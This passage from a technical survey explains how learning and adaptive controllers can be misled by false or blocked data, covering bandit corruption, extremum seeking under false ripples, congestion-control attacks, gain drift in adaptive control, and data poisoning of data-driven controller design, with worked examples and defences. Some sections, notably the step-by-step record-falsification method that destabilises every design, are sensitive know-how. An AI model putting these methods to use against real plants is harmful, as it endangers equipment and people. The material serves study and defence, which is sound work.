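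For a million episodes, √T is 1,000. An attacker with C = 100 adds 10,000 to the bound, which is small over that many episodes. With C = 1,000, the added term is a million, so the guarantee no longer rules out a substantial loss in every episode. The guarantee therefore doesn't protect against an attacker whose budget is of order √T, and Rangi and colleagues showed that attacks can succeed with a budget of that order. Low regret also doesn't guarantee safety in any one episode, since a robot could have low regret over a million episodes and still drive down the stairs in one of them.

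Many guarantees for bandits assume a weaker attacker, who has to choose the false rewards before seeing which option the learner picks. As Jun and colleagues explain, one robust algorithm from 2018 also measures the attacker's total change to the rewards differently, counting the largest change prepared in each round even if the learner picks another option. On the two network routes, an attacker who prepared to lower A's reward by 0.6 in every round would make a total change of 600,000 by that measure. The attacker who waits for the controller's choice makes a total change of only about 740. A guarantee that is strong under one measure can therefore be useless under the other.

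No bandit algorithm can guarantee regret below order C unless the learner has access to some rewards known to be genuine, for example through verification.

When a controller explores more, an attacker has to change its rewards by a larger total amount. If the network controller picked a route at random in one round out of a hundred, it would try A about 5,000 times in a million rounds even while B looked better. The attacker's total change would rise from about 740 to about 3,000. But the controller would also make those random choices when nobody was attacking, and would lose about 1,500 in reward by trying B.

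Robust training, which Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues list among the existing defences, can prepare a policy for a reward change that the designer suspects. Suppose the controller sees average rewards of 0.2 for route A and 0.5 for route B, and its designer suspects that someone has lowered A's rewards by up to 0.6. A's true average could then be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. Always using the same route, whether A or B, could lose up to 0.3 per round compared with using the better one. Choosing each route half the time limits the average loss to 0.15.

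This policy also makes the deception much harder to sustain. The controller keeps trying A, so the attacker has to falsify about 500,000 rewards in a million rounds, changing them by a total of 300,000. If the attacker stops, A's average starts to recover. The drawback is that the controller loses 0.15 in reward per round if A is in fact the worse route.

The protection depends on the designer allowing for a large enough change. If the attacker reports 0 for every use of A, a designer who allows for a change of 0.6 will conclude that A's true average is at most 0.6. The policy with the smallest worst-case loss then uses B in five rounds out of six. Since A's true average is 0.8, the controller loses 0.25 per round, almost as much as with no defence. The designer could allow for larger changes but must set some limit, because no learner can do well if the rewards may be false in any way.

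## Controllers that test small changes and follow the measured result

A reinforcement learner estimates the value of each action, whereas a self-tuning optimiser only compares neighbouring settings and moves towards the one with the better result. An attacker can therefore steer the optimiser by falsifying the small difference between two settings' measured results, without making either setting look especially good or bad.

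### Extremum seeking

Extremum seeking makes these comparisons with a steady oscillation. Oliveira (2026), in *Extremum Seeking Control*, traces the method to a 1922 scheme for electric railways by the French engineer Maurice LeBlanc. He compares it to a cook adding a little salt, tasting the soup, and deciding what to do next. The method needs no model of the plant, and engineers used it for decades before a rigorous proof of its stability appeared in 2000.

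Suppose a pump runs at speed θ with efficiency J(θ), and nobody knows which speed is best. The controller sets

θ = m + a sin ωt,

where m is the centre of the oscillation, a is its amplitude and ω is its frequency. If m is below the best speed, efficiency rises and falls in step with the speed. If m is above it, efficiency falls when the speed rises. For a small a, the efficiency is roughly

J(m) + J′(m) × a sin ωt,

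where J′(m) is the slope of the efficiency curve at m. The controller multiplies the measured efficiency by (2/a) sin ωt and averages the product over whole cycles. The first term then averages to zero, because a sine wave is negative as much as it is positive. The second averages to J′(m), because sin² averages one half. The controller moves m uphill at a rate proportional to this estimated slope and stops when the estimate reaches zero.

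A constant sensor error disappears in the same way as the first term. If the efficiency sensor always reads 3 units too low, the pump still settles at the best speed.

### A false ripple

An error that oscillates in step with the speed does not average out. If an attacker adds b sin ωt to the measured efficiency, the multiplication and averaging turn it into b/a, so the estimated slope becomes J′(m) + b/a.

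Let J(θ) = −(θ − 5)², so that the best speed is 5 and the slope at m is −2(m − 5). The controller stops where

−2(m − 5) + b/a = 0,

which gives

m = 5 + b/(2a).

With a = 0.1, a false ripple of b = 0.02 moves the pump to 5.1 and lowers its efficiency by 0.01. A ripple ten times as large, b = 0.2, moves it to 6 and lowers its efficiency by 1, a hundred times as much.

This is hard to see in the measurements. At a speed of 6, real efficiency falls by about 0.2 when the speed rises by 0.1, which cancels the false ripple. The measured efficiency therefore hardly responds to the oscillation, just as at a real peak. Its average is also accurate, because the false ripple averages zero. An operator might notice that the pump used to be more efficient, but on a new pump there would be no earlier readings to compare with.

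A faulty sensor can produce the same ripple. Suppose vibration makes the efficiency sensor read 0.2 too high for each extra unit of speed. The speed oscillates by 0.1, so the error oscillates by 0.02 in step with it, and the pump settles at 5.1.

Increasing the test oscillation's amplitude, a, makes the controller harder to mislead, but it also keeps the pump away from its best speed more of the time, which lowers average efficiency by a²/2. Under an attack with a ripple of 0.2, raising a from 0.1 to 0.38 would cut the total loss from about 1 to 0.14. Without an attack, the same change would raise the loss from 0.005 to 0.07.

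The attacker has to match the oscillation's frequency and, roughly, its timing. A ripple a quarter of a cycle out of step has no effect, and a ripple half a cycle out of step pushes the pump the other way, to 4 instead of 6. Anyone who can measure the pump's speed can work out the frequency and timing, because the oscillation is physically present in the plant.

### A ripple from a competitor

The ripple can also come from another participant. *Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (Tang, Javed and colleagues, 2024) analyses games in which each player uses a form of extremum seeking to improve its own payoff. The paper compares a player's oscillation to an encryption key, because the player adds the oscillation to its action and then uses the same oscillation to extract the action's effect from the result.

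In their example, two companies adjust their prices this way, and each measures its own profit accurately. Company 2 learns the frequency of company 1's price oscillation and adds a copy of it to its own price. Whenever company 1 charges slightly more, company 2 does too, so company 1 loses fewer customers than it otherwise would. Company 1's algorithm attributes this benefit to its own higher price and keeps raising it. Company 2 thus makes company 1 misestimate the slope of its profit with respect to price by changing the market conditions, without falsifying any reading.

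Company 2 adjusts the strength of the copied signal until its profit reaches a chosen target, which was 1,000 in the simulation. According to the formulas of Tang and colleagues, this raises company 1's price from 43.3 to 58.3 and lowers its profit from 889 to 828, while company 2's profit rises from 222 to 1,000. Some players are immune, but only if their payoffs have a special form. *Deception in Oligopoly Games via Adaptive Nash Seeking Systems* (2025) continues this work and also depends on one player knowing how another explores.

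An attack can also multiply the controller's information by a false factor instead of adding a false signal to it. In *Extremum Seeking Under Persistent Gradient Deception*, Galarza-Jimenez, Poveda and colleagues studied multiplicative attacks designed to make the controller unstable. For instance, if a factor of −1 reversed the estimated slope, the pump would move away from its best speed for as long as the attack lasted. They found that the system can remain stable if it counters the attack "sufficiently often". If the factor were −1 for 30 per cent of the time, the pump would still get closer to its best speed overall.

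### Missing data

An attacker who can't alter messages may still be able to block them, which security researchers call denial of service. *Resilient Extremum Seeking Control for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Denial-of-Service Attacks* (Teixeira, Coutinho and colleagues, 2026) studies this for an extremum seeker that communicates with its plant over a network. Blocking makes data missing rather than false, and the damage depends on what the system uses in place of the missing data.

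In their proposed design, the controller and the plant each keep using the last value they received, so the search pauses during an attack and resumes afterwards. In their simulated example, each successful exchange removes about 1 per cent of the remaining error, and there are ten exchanges per second. Halving the error takes about 7 seconds without an attack and about 69 seconds if the attacker blocks 90 per cent of exchanges. They proved that the setting still gets close to the optimum as long as the attacker blocks less than 100 per cent. The proof covers plants that respond instantly, and they leave plants with dynamics of their own to future work.

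Replacing a missing command with zero is much more dangerous. Teixeira and colleagues simulated this with a cost of (θ − 5)², which is the pump's efficiency curve turned upside down, and the same test amplitude of 0.1. The attacker blocks commands only while the oscillation is above its centre. The plant then receives a setting of 0, where the cost is 25, and the sensor measures that cost accurately. But the controller attributes this cost to the slightly raised setting it sent, so higher settings appear to have a very high cost, and it keeps lowering the setting to about 0. Blocking commands only during the lower half of each oscillation drives the setting to about 10, where the cost is also 25.

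This attacker never falsifies a message, but the controller still ends up with false pairs of settings and costs. As with the false ripple, the bias is proportional to 1/a, so a smaller test oscillation increases it.

### PCC and its paired trials

Computers that send data over the internet must choose how fast to send it. The standard protocol, TCP, traditionally treats a lost packet as a sign of congestion and halves its sending rate. That is the wrong response if a faulty link loses packets at random. *PCC* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2014) replaced the fixed rule with experiments on live traffic.

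PCC (Performance-oriented Congestion Control) combines throughput and packet loss into a single number, the utility. From a current rate r, it decides what to do next as follows:

1. It sends at r(1 + ε) for one short interval and at r(1 − ε) for another, in random order. At first, ε is 0.01.
2. It repeats the pair of trials.
3. If the faster rate has the higher utility in both pairs, PCC speeds up. If the slower rate wins both, it slows down.
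4. If the results are inconclusive, PCC returns to r and tries again with ε raised by 0.01, up to a maximum of 0.05.

The larger steps help PCC overcome random noise. Random loss also tends to affect both rates about equally, so PCC still chooses the faster one if the link has spare capacity. In tests between 510 pairs of computers on the public internet, PCC's median throughput was 5.52 times that of CUBIC, a widely used version of TCP.

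In *(Self) Driving Under the Influence* (2019), Meier, Holterbach and colleagues argued that an attacker who controls a link on the route could exploit these trials. The attacker would drop selected packets, causing real losses that make the faster and slower rates yield the same utility. PCC would then be unable to choose a direction, and ε would climb to its maximum. The sending rate would keep fluctuating by up to 5 per cent either way without converging on the right value.

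Meier and colleagues add that doing this to many senders at once could cause large swings in traffic at a shared destination. But PCC randomises the order of its trials, so the senders' fluctuations would partly cancel out. If 100 senders each transmit 10 megabits per second and fluctuate by 0.5, their combined rate of 1,000 swings by 50 when they are in step, but typically by only about 5 when they fluctuate independently. The attacker would therefore have to synchronise the senders to get the full effect, and Meier and colleagues do not explain how.

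### Pytheas and shared decisions

In PCC, each sender learns from its own traffic. *Pytheas* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2017) pools reports from many users to improve services such as video streaming. It groups sessions that share features such as location or network address range, tries out options, and favours those that work better for the group as a whole.

A few dishonest clients could therefore affect everyone in their group. Meier and colleagues describe a botnet, a set of hijacked computers, that reports poor video quality so that the system lowers the resolution for the whole group. Someone who controls the network could also slow traffic from one video server. Entire groups might then switch to another server and overload it.

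The number of false reports needed to change the system's choice depends on how close the options are. Suppose a group's clients report an average quality of 0.8 from server X, and server Y is known to deliver 0.7. If the system compares simple averages and 15 per cent of the clients falsely report 0, X's average drops to 0.68 and the whole group moves to Y.

Meier and colleagues simulated an attack only on Blink, a system that reroutes traffic when at least half of a small sample of connections resend packets. They did not run experiments on PCC or Pytheas. They used 2,000 legitimate connections and 105 malicious ones. The malicious connections stayed active so that Blink would keep them in its sample, and after about 200 seconds they made up half of it. The simulations matched the researchers' calculations. But Blink follows a fixed rule, so the result shows that a small amount of false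 traffic can trigger a bad decision, not that it can corrupt what a system learns.

### An outside supervisor

Meier and colleagues mainly propose separating the fast system, which they call the driver, from a slower supervisor. The driver reports its state to the supervisor, which compares this state with a model of plausible network behaviour and estimates the risk that someone is feeding the driver false inputs. The supervisor then sends back the range within which the driver may act.

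If a supervisor limits the pump to speeds from 4.5 to 5.5, the false ripple of 0.2 can push it no further than 5.5, and the loss is 0.25 instead of 1. But if wear changes the best speed to 7, the pump will be stuck at 5.5, and the loss will be 2.25 until someone widens the range. Setting the range well requires knowledge of the plant, and extremum seeking is attractive largely because it works without that knowledge.

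Meier and colleagues acknowledge that a supervisor would also slow the driver down if every action had to wait for approval. Letting the driver act first would avoid the delay, but someone would have to work out which actions are safe to take unchecked. Their other general countermeasures have costs too:

| Countermeasure | Stated cost or difficulty |
|---|---|
| Encrypt or authenticate inputs | Common protocols would have to change, and programmable network hardware lacked the necessary operations in 2019. |
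| Combine several independent inputs | Some applications have only one, and it is hard to be sure that an attacker can't manipulate them all. |
| Verify inputs with extra measurements | Decisions take longer. |
| Test and verify the program | No general method can verify every network program that stores information between packets. |
| Hide or vary the decision rules | This is a weaker protection, suitable only alongside others, and may reduce performance. |

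For PCC, Meier and colleagues suggest watching for losses that always coincide with the faster or slower trials, and lowering the maximum ε. A maximum of 0.02 would limit the fluctuations to 2 per cent, but PCC raises ε to escape from noise, so the lower limit might leave it stuck more often when nobody is attacking. For Pytheas, they suggest looking at how reports vary within a group and separately handling clients with unusually low throughput. This would help whether those clients are lying or have a genuine problem. Liars could still report figures just low enough to pass as ordinary, as Zakir and colleagues' simulated robots did. Meier and colleagues only sketch all of these measures and tested none of them.

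### Corrupted inputs in the 2026 CCLab tests

More recent experiments have measured how false inputs affect congestion controllers, the programs that set sending rates. In *CCLab*, Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an adversary to falsify one input, the minimum round-trip time. Many controllers use this value, the shortest time measured between sending a packet and receiving a reply, to detect whether queues are forming.

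The adversary could change this input by up to 5 per cent or up to 50 per cent in either direction. The researchers rewarded it for reducing the share of available bandwidth that the controller used. They also penalised it if queueing delays fell below their normal level, because a controller can shorten its queues by sending less. Without this penalty, lower bandwidth use might have been a reasonable trade-off and not a failure.

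| Controller | Design | Bandwidth used normally | Input changed by up to 5% | Input changed by up to 50% |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Canopy | Learned | 94.3% | 94.2% | 91.7% |
| Orca | Learned | 81.4% | 80.5% | 73.7% |
| BBR | Hand-written | 81.5% | 76.9% | 66.8% |
| Vegas | Hand-written | 70.9% | 70.8% | 60.3% |

The two learned controllers held up better, but their training had ended before these tests, and only the adversary adapted. The table therefore describes attacks on trained controllers, not poisoning. Chen and colleagues also present these tests as a measure of sensitivity to bad inputs, because a real attacker could rarely change this measurement directly.

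In a second set of tests, the adversary varied the link's actual bandwidth and left the measurements accurate. The worst traces of bandwidth over time lowered bandwidth use by 7 percentage points for Canopy, 12 for Orca, and between 17 and 30 for four hand-written controllers. The tests did not include PCC.

Chen and colleagues then retrained Orca on a mixture of ordinary and hostile traces. When 20 per cent of the traces were hostile, Orca's bandwidth use on a hostile test trace rose from 85.5 to 91.7 per cent. After retraining on hostile traces alone, it fell to 57.2 per cent on that trace, and from 95.6 to 34.2 per cent on randomly generated traces. The retraining was deliberate and took place outside normal operation, so it wasn't a poisoning experiment either. But it suggests that a controller that kept learning while an attacker chose its network conditions could become much worse at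 handling ordinary traffic, even if every measurement it received was correct.

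## False measurements in adaptive and data-driven control

Some controllers learn from measurements without comparing scores. An adaptive controller can adjust its gain (how strongly it reacts) directly from the measured error. A data-driven controller is calculated from recorded measurements. In both cases, false measurements can make the control loop unstable, so that the plant moves further and further from its target.

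### A gain that creeps upward

Let x be a plant's deviation from its target. It changes at the rate

x′ = ax + u,

where u is the command and a is a positive number that the designer doesn't know. Without control, the deviation would feed on itself, as in a chemical reactor whose reaction speeds up as it warms. The controller reads the deviation as y and commands

u = −ky.

If the sensor is accurate, any gain k above a brings the deviation to zero. Since the designer doesn't know a, the controller raises k for as long as it measures a deviation:

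k′ = γy²,

where γ (gamma) sets the speed of adaptation. Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2023), in *Funnel control*, prove that this works for every plant of this simple kind, provided the designer knows in which direction the command pushes. The deviation goes to zero and the gain settles at a finite value.

The gain can never come down, because y² is never negative. That becomes a problem if the sensor has a constant bias n, so that y = x + n. Once k is well above a, the plant settles where the two terms of its equation cancel, at

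x = −kn/(k − a).

The sensor then reads

y = −an/(k − a),

which is small but not zero, so the gain keeps rising at the rate γa²n²/(k − a)². Multiplying both sides by (k − a)² and integrating gives, for a gain that starts near a,

(k − a)³ ≈ 3γa²n²t.

With a = 1, n = 0.1 and γ = 10, the right-hand side is 0.3t, with t in seconds. The gain reaches 6 after seven minutes and 11 after 56 minutes. Between those times, the magnitude of the reading falls from 0.02 to 0.01, so control would appear to an operator to be improving.

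A high gain does no harm in these equations, but real actuators take time to respond. Suppose the actuator has two lags of 0.1 seconds each that the designer left out. For a fixed gain, the loop's behaviour then depends on the solutions of

(s − 1)(0.1s + 1)² + k = 0,

or, multiplied out,

0.01s³ + 0.19s² + 0.8s + (k − 1) = 0.

A standard test for such equations shows that the loop is stable only if 0.19 × 0.8 is greater than 0.01(k − 1), so k must stay below 16.2. The gain reaches this limit after 15.2³ / 0.3, or about 11,700 seconds (three and a quarter hours). The plant then starts to oscillate, which increases y² and makes the gain rise even faster.

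If a technician removes the bias after two hours, the drift stops but the gain stays at 13.9. The plant works, yet an actuator only 16 per cent stronger would now make it unstable.

A smaller bias only delays the failure. The time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the bias, so a bias of 0.01 would take almost two weeks. An oscillating error causes failure much sooner. If the error swings between −0.1 and 0.1 about three times a second (20 radians per second), the gain passes 16.2 in less than five minutes. Feedback moves the plant until it nearly cancels a constant bias in the reading, but the plant cannot follow such a fast oscillation, so the reading stays large and the gain keeps climbing.

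The adaptation rule also has no way to distinguish a biased sensor from a real force on the plant. Since y = x + n, the reading obeys

y′ = ay + u − an,

exactly as if the sensor were accurate and something were pushing the plant with a constant force of −an. Berger and colleagues give an exact example with a real push that approaches 3. The deviation falls as (1 + t)^(−1/3), while the gain is 3(1 + t)^(1/3) − 3. At t = 999, the deviation is down to 0.1 and the gain is up to 27. The controller achieves its objective, and the gain grows without limit.

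### The dispute over robustness

By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable. The proofs assumed that the designer knew the plant's basic structure and that no disturbances acted on it. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, objected that no physical plant meets these conditions, because every plant has fast dynamics that the model omits and picks up disturbances such as mains hum.

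They simulated a model reference adaptive controller designed for a first-order plant, but gave the plant an extra pair of fast, well-damped poles. They then added a disturbance to the output before the controller measured it, which affects the controller just as a false reading would.

With a disturbance of 0.5 sin 8t, the output seemed to settle into a small, steady oscillation, but one of the gains drifted until the loop became unstable. A constant disturbance of 3 had the same effect with the target held at zero. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability was inversely proportional to the square of the part of the disturbance that feedback did not remove. Because feedback suppresses constant errors well, the constant disturbance had to be much larger to cause instability in a similar time.

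A second mechanism destabilized the loop faster. At 16.1 radians per second, the simulated plant's response lagged half a cycle behind the command, so feedback that should have opposed the oscillation reinforced it. A disturbance of 0.5 at that frequency made the loop unstable in a run of about 70 seconds, compared with more than 500 seconds for the same amplitude at 8 radians per second. A target oscillating at 16.1 radians per second also made the loop unstable, even though every measurement was accurate. Someone who could test an identical plant could find this frequency in advance.

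Rohrs and colleagues reported that filtering the output left the basic problem unchanged, and that filtering the error only lowered the frequency at which a disturbance caused damage.

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues concluded in 1983 that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence. Their journal version (1985), published under the same title, is milder. In it, they accept such controllers where something else guarantees stability, for example a switch to a backup controller known to be stable. They also discuss a remedy that other researchers had proposed, varying the target enough for the measurements to reveal the right parameters. They warn that these variations must be strong enough at low frequencies to swamp the disturbance.

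Karl Åström explained the drift in a commentary printed with the 1985 paper. When the target is constant, all the parameter settings along a line fit the data equally well, and a disturbance pushes the parameters along that line. When the target oscillates, only one setting fits. Åström suggested monitoring whether the signals carry enough information and, if they don't, adding small perturbations or switching off the adaptation. He summed this up as "don't fit a model to bad data." This rule is harder to follow when an attacker has chosen the data, because a false signal can vary as richly as a real one.

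### Dead zones, leakage and projection

Engineers have three classical ways to stop the drift, and each changes the rule for k′.

A dead zone switches adaptation off while the reading is small. Berger and colleagues let the gain rise in proportion to

|y| × (|y| − λ)

when |y| is greater than a chosen width λ (lambda), and hold it constant otherwise. In the example with a bias of 0.1, a width of 0.05 stops the gain at about 3, because the reading has by then shrunk to 0.05. They prove that the gain converges to a finite value for every bounded disturbance. The price is that the reading need only come within λ of the target.

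A finite gain can still be too high. In the example, the gain levels off at a + an/λ, so a constant bias above 0.76 would push it above 16.2. The proof does not rule this out because it covers a plant without the actuator lags. The dead zone is less effective against fast ripples, because feedback never brings the reading down into the zone. A ripple of 0.1 would still make the loop unstable, though in about ten minutes instead of five.

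Leakage lets the gain decay continually:

k′ = γy² − σk.

With σ (sigma) equal to 0.01, the gain settles at 2.9 under the bias of 0.1. But the gain also leaks when the sensor is accurate. It falls until it is barely high enough to control the plant, and only a lasting deviation keeps it from falling further. The system then settles at k = a, with a deviation of √(σa/γ), or about 0.03.

Karafyllis and Krstic (2024), in *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control*, stress that this leftover error depends on the unknown plant, so the designer can't know its size beforehand. For a similar controller with extra damping, their formula gives a resting deviation of 0.31 at the values used in their simulation, even without a disturbance. The design in *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Global Practical IOS and Zero Asymptotic Gain* (2023) avoids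 leakage by combining a dead zone with stronger feedback, and keeps the plant and the gain bounded under every bounded disturbance.

Parameter projection puts a hard limit on the gain. With a limit of 10, the gain in the example reaches 10 after about 40 minutes and stays there, and the loop remains stable. The designer has to pick a limit above *a*, because a lower gain cannot stabilize the plant, and below 16.2, because the lags make the loop unstable at higher gains.

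Choosing the projection limit can be difficult. In *Adaptive Pressure Control for Use in Variable-Thrust Rocket Development* (2017), projection prevented drift in experiments, but the paper reports that no well-defined procedure exists for setting the limit. One method it mentions is to run the controller without projection and see how far the parameters normally range, but false measurements during those runs would make the limit too loose. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013) calculates suitable limits for a class of simple plants with neglected dynamics, proves that all signals then stay bounded, and demonstrates this with Rohrs and colleagues' example.

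The table compares the rules on the reactor-like plant with two actuator lags. The ripple is the one at 20 radians per second, and all values are approximate.

| Rule | Gain under a constant bias of 0.1 | Constant bias that causes instability | Ripple that causes instability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No remedy | Grows until unstable | Any | Any |
| Dead zone of 0.05 | 3 | Above 0.76 | Above 0.05 |
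| Leakage of 0.01 | 2.9 | Above 1.9 | Above 0.16 |
| Projection, limit of 10 | 10 | None | None |

Projection looks best here because the example assumes that the designer chose a good limit. Sanei and French compared projection with the dead zone by worst-case cost for simple plants. They found that the dead zone does better if the designer knows how large the disturbance can be and knowledge of the plant is vague enough. That favours the dead zone for ordinary noise. An attacker, however, chooses the size of the disturbance. Projection relies instead on facts about the plant, which false readings do not change.

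None of the three corrects the reading. With the gain at its limit of 10 and a sensor bias of 1, the loop is stable, but the plant stays 1.1 away from its target.

### A controller computed from altered records

In data-driven control, an engineer applies varied commands to the plant, records how it responds, and computes a controller from the whole batch of data. Direct methods do this without first estimating a model. Once the records are stored, an attacker can alter them without time pressure and without needing access to the plant.

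Suppose a plant changes in steps according to

x⁺ = 1.2x + u,

where x⁺ is the next value of x. Each record consists of a state, a command and the next state. An attacker subtracts half the command from every recorded next state. The record (x = 1, u = 1, x⁺ = 2.2), for instance, becomes (1, 1, 1.7). All the altered records now fit

x⁺ = 1.2x + 0.5u

perfectly, so the command appears to be half as strong as it is.

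An engineer who wants to bring x to zero in one step calculates u = −2.4x. On the apparent plant this gives 1.2x − 1.2x = 0. On the true plant it gives

x⁺ = 1.2x − 2.4x = −1.2x.

The state changes sign and grows by 20 per cent at every step, so a deviation of 1 becomes 6.2 after ten steps. The correct controller would have been u = −1.2x.

This attack depends on the engineer's goal and might fail if that goal were more cautious. If the engineer wanted only to halve x at each step, the altered records would lead to u = −1.4x, and the true plant would follow x⁺ = −0.2x, which is stable.

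It also depends on a mismatch between the records and the live readings. Suppose nobody alters the records, but the sensor reads half the true value, y = x/2. The readings then obey y⁺ = 1.2y + 0.5u, so the command again seems half as strong, and the engineer again arrives at a gain of 2.4. While the same sensor feeds the controller, the command is −2.4y = −1.2x, which is correct. The plant becomes unstable only if someone repairs the sensor, because the command is then −2.4x.

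### Attacks tailored to the design method

In *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods*, Russo and Proutiere (2021) presented what was, to their knowledge, the first analysis of data poisoning against such methods. Their attacker can read and alter the records and knows how the engineer will compute the controller, but does not know the plant.

The main target was Virtual Reference Feedback Tuning. In this method, the engineer specifies how the finished system should respond, then calculates the reference signal that would have produced the recorded output if the system had responded that way. The difference between this virtual reference and the recorded output is the error the controller would have received. A least-squares fit finds the controller that turns this error into the recorded commands.

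The attacker has to solve a nested optimisation problem. The inner problem is the engineer's fitting of the controller, and the outer problem is to find the limited change to the records that makes the fitted controller perform worst on the original data. Russo and Proutiere could not guarantee the best attack, because the outer problem is not convex and a search may stop at a solution that is only locally best. Their program alternately improves the changes to the commands and the changes to the outputs.

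They tested it on a simulated flexible transmission, a standard test case, with 512 samples per record. They limited the total size of the changes to a percentage of the record's size. The table shows how often the resulting controller made the system unstable when the engineer had used random commands.

| Limit on changes to commands | Output changes up to 1% | Output changes up to 3.7% | Output changes up to 5.7% |
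|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 34.4% | 75.2% |
| 20% | 0% | 54.7% | 88.9% |

Random noise added to the commands did far less harm, even at the 20 per cent limit, so the damage depended more on which changes were made than on how large they were.

The results were less regular when the engineer used a single long pulse as the command. With the 20 per cent limit on commands, 47.1 per cent of systems were unstable when the attacker could change the outputs by 1 per cent, but only 1.6 per cent were unstable when the attacker could change them by 5.7 per cent. The attacker maximised the engineer's fitting error, which is a poor guide to instability in that case. In a separate attack, the attacker tried to triple the controller's parameters. The parameters moved quickly towards the chosen values, but the system's response barely changed.

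Russo and Proutiere derived a bound showing that, in theory, varied commands make the fitted parameters harder to shift. In the experiments, however, the random commands led to many more unstable systems at the larger limits.

When the commands were left untouched, attacks caused instability at only one intermediate limit, in 0.2 per cent of runs. Russo and Proutiere concluded that a strict check on the recorded commands might reduce the impact of an attack. That conclusion holds for output changes of a few per cent, but the half-strength example, which also left the commands untouched, succeeded by changing the outputs much more.

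### An attack that works on every design

*Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (Digge, Vanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that no longer requires knowledge of the design method. The attacker has the recorded commands and states, and assumes only that the engineer will choose a controller that stabilises the plant the records appear to describe. The attacker does not change the commands, because the engineer chose them and might notice.

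The idea is easiest to see on the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u. The attacker subtracts 2x from every recorded next state, and the records then fit

x⁺ = −0.8x + u.

A controller u = Kx stabilises this apparent plant only if −0.8 + K lies between −1 and 1, so K must be between −0.2 and 1.8. On the true plant, each step multiplies x by 1.2 + K, which is then between 1 and 3. Every controller that stabilises the apparent plant therefore makes x grow on the true one. For example, K = 0.8 appears to bring x to zero in a single step, but it doubles x at every step.

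For a plant with several state variables, the attacker adds δ (delta) times the current state to each recorded next state. The behaviour of such a plant under control depends on a set of numbers called eigenvalues, and the plant is stable if all of them have a magnitude below 1. The attack shifts every eigenvalue by the same amount:

apparent eigenvalue = true eigenvalue + δ.

The engineer makes the apparent eigenvalues smaller than 1 in magnitude, so the true ones must have magnitudes larger than |δ| − 1. If |δ| is at least 2, every true eigenvalue has a magnitude above 1 and the system is unstable.

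Digge and colleagues also proved that no smaller shift of this kind can guarantee success. With δ = −1, the example plant would appear to follow x⁺ = 0.2x + u. An engineer who chose K = −0.5 would stabilise both the apparent plant and the true one, so the attack would fail. An attacker who knows the engineer's habits can succeed with a smaller shift, as the half-strength example shows. Digge and colleagues suggest that shifting only the eigenvalues closest to instability might also need smaller changes.

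Changing each next state separately works if the file stores independent one-step records. In a continuous recording, each next state is also the current state of the following step, so the false values have to fit together. Digge and colleagues build them one at a time:

1. The attacker keeps the first state as it is.
2. At each step, the attacker takes the error introduced so far and writes it as a weighted sum of recorded states, with weights that make the corresponding commands cancel out.
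3. The same weights, applied to the recorded next states, show how the real plant would have carried that error forward. The attacker needs no model for this, because the records already contain the answer.
4. The attacker adds δ times the current false state, and the total is the error for the next step.

For the example plant, suppose the recording starts at x = 1 and the commands are 0.5 and then −1. The true states are 1, 1.7 and 1.04. With δ = −2, the false states are 1, −0.3 and −0.76. A plant with a factor of −0.8 would have produced exactly these values, so the engineer can find no contradiction within the recording.

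Digge and colleagues tested both versions on a simulated batch reactor with four state variables and two commands. The recording had 15 steps, with random commands between −1 and 1, and δ was −2. The engineer's program, a published method for computing a controller directly from data, reported success each time. On the true reactor, all eigenvalues were outside the stable range and the states diverged exponentially. The result was the same with random measurement errors of up to 0.05. Noisier recordings required a larger shift.

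The guarantee holds for linear plants whose full state is measurable, provided the recorded commands are varied enough. Anyone who knew the reactor's normal temperatures and concentrations would probably have noticed the falsified recording in Digge and colleagues' test, although they describe it as difficult to detect. The error in the continuous recording grew exponentially. Their reactor model implies that it eventually grew by a factor of about 1.6 per step, or several hundredfold over the recording. A design program that receives only the numbers lacks the information needed to recognize them as abnormal. Estimating a model first would at least let engineers compare it with what they know about the plant. Digge and colleagues point out that direct methods give up this safeguard.

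### When the design is repeated

These attacks all target a controller that an engineer computes once. A controller could also recompute itself every hour from its latest measurements, and it would then be learning during operation. Published work on poisoning such controllers appears to be scarce.

In the nearest study, *Deception Against Data-Driven Linear-Quadratic Control* (2025), the defender deceives the attacker. The attacker learns from data how best to disturb a plant. The defender, who knows the plant, adds a state-dependent command that steers the attacker's learning towards a harmless policy chosen beforehand. An attacker with the same knowledge could presumably steer an honest learner in a similar way. *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (2026) is also relevant because its attack applies a precomputed alteration to new data as they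 arrive, while keeping a chosen anomaly score unchanged.

Defences for a controller designed once may not protect one that is redesigned repeatedly during operation. *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (2026) considers an attacker who knows the whole system and can alter measurement records in unprotected storage by any amount. It assumes that the recorded commands are in protected storage and that measurements taken while the controller runs are genuine. Under repeated redesign, those measurements become the records for the next design, so an attacker who can reach them gets a new chance to falsify the data each time.

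Learning again from new data may not correct a single attack, even after accurate records replace the false ones. Suppose the plant is x⁺ = 1.2x + u and an attacker poisons only the first batch of data, which results in the controller u = −2.4x. The later records are accurate, but they all satisfy both u = −2.4x and x⁺ = −1.2x. Because the command is always proportional to the state, the controller cannot use these records to separate the effects of the two on the next state.

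If the program keeps its old estimate of the command's strength, 0.5, and updates only the factor that multiplies x, it concludes that the plant follows x⁺ = 0 × x + 0.5u. Such a plant needs no control, so the next controller is u = 0. The true plant then follows x⁺ = 1.2x, so the program estimates the factor as 1.2 again and returns to u = −2.4x. It alternates between these two controllers, and the deviation grows by 20 per cent per step under both, even though every record since the first batch has been correct.

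Small random changes to the commands would end the cycle, because they let the program estimate both numbers again. The program could keep the poisoned batch. If the commands vary independently of the state and half of the pooled records are accurate, the estimated strength rises to 0.75. The program then chooses u = −1.6x, and the true plant follows x⁺ = −0.4x, which is stable.

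## Software agents that learn skills from their own records

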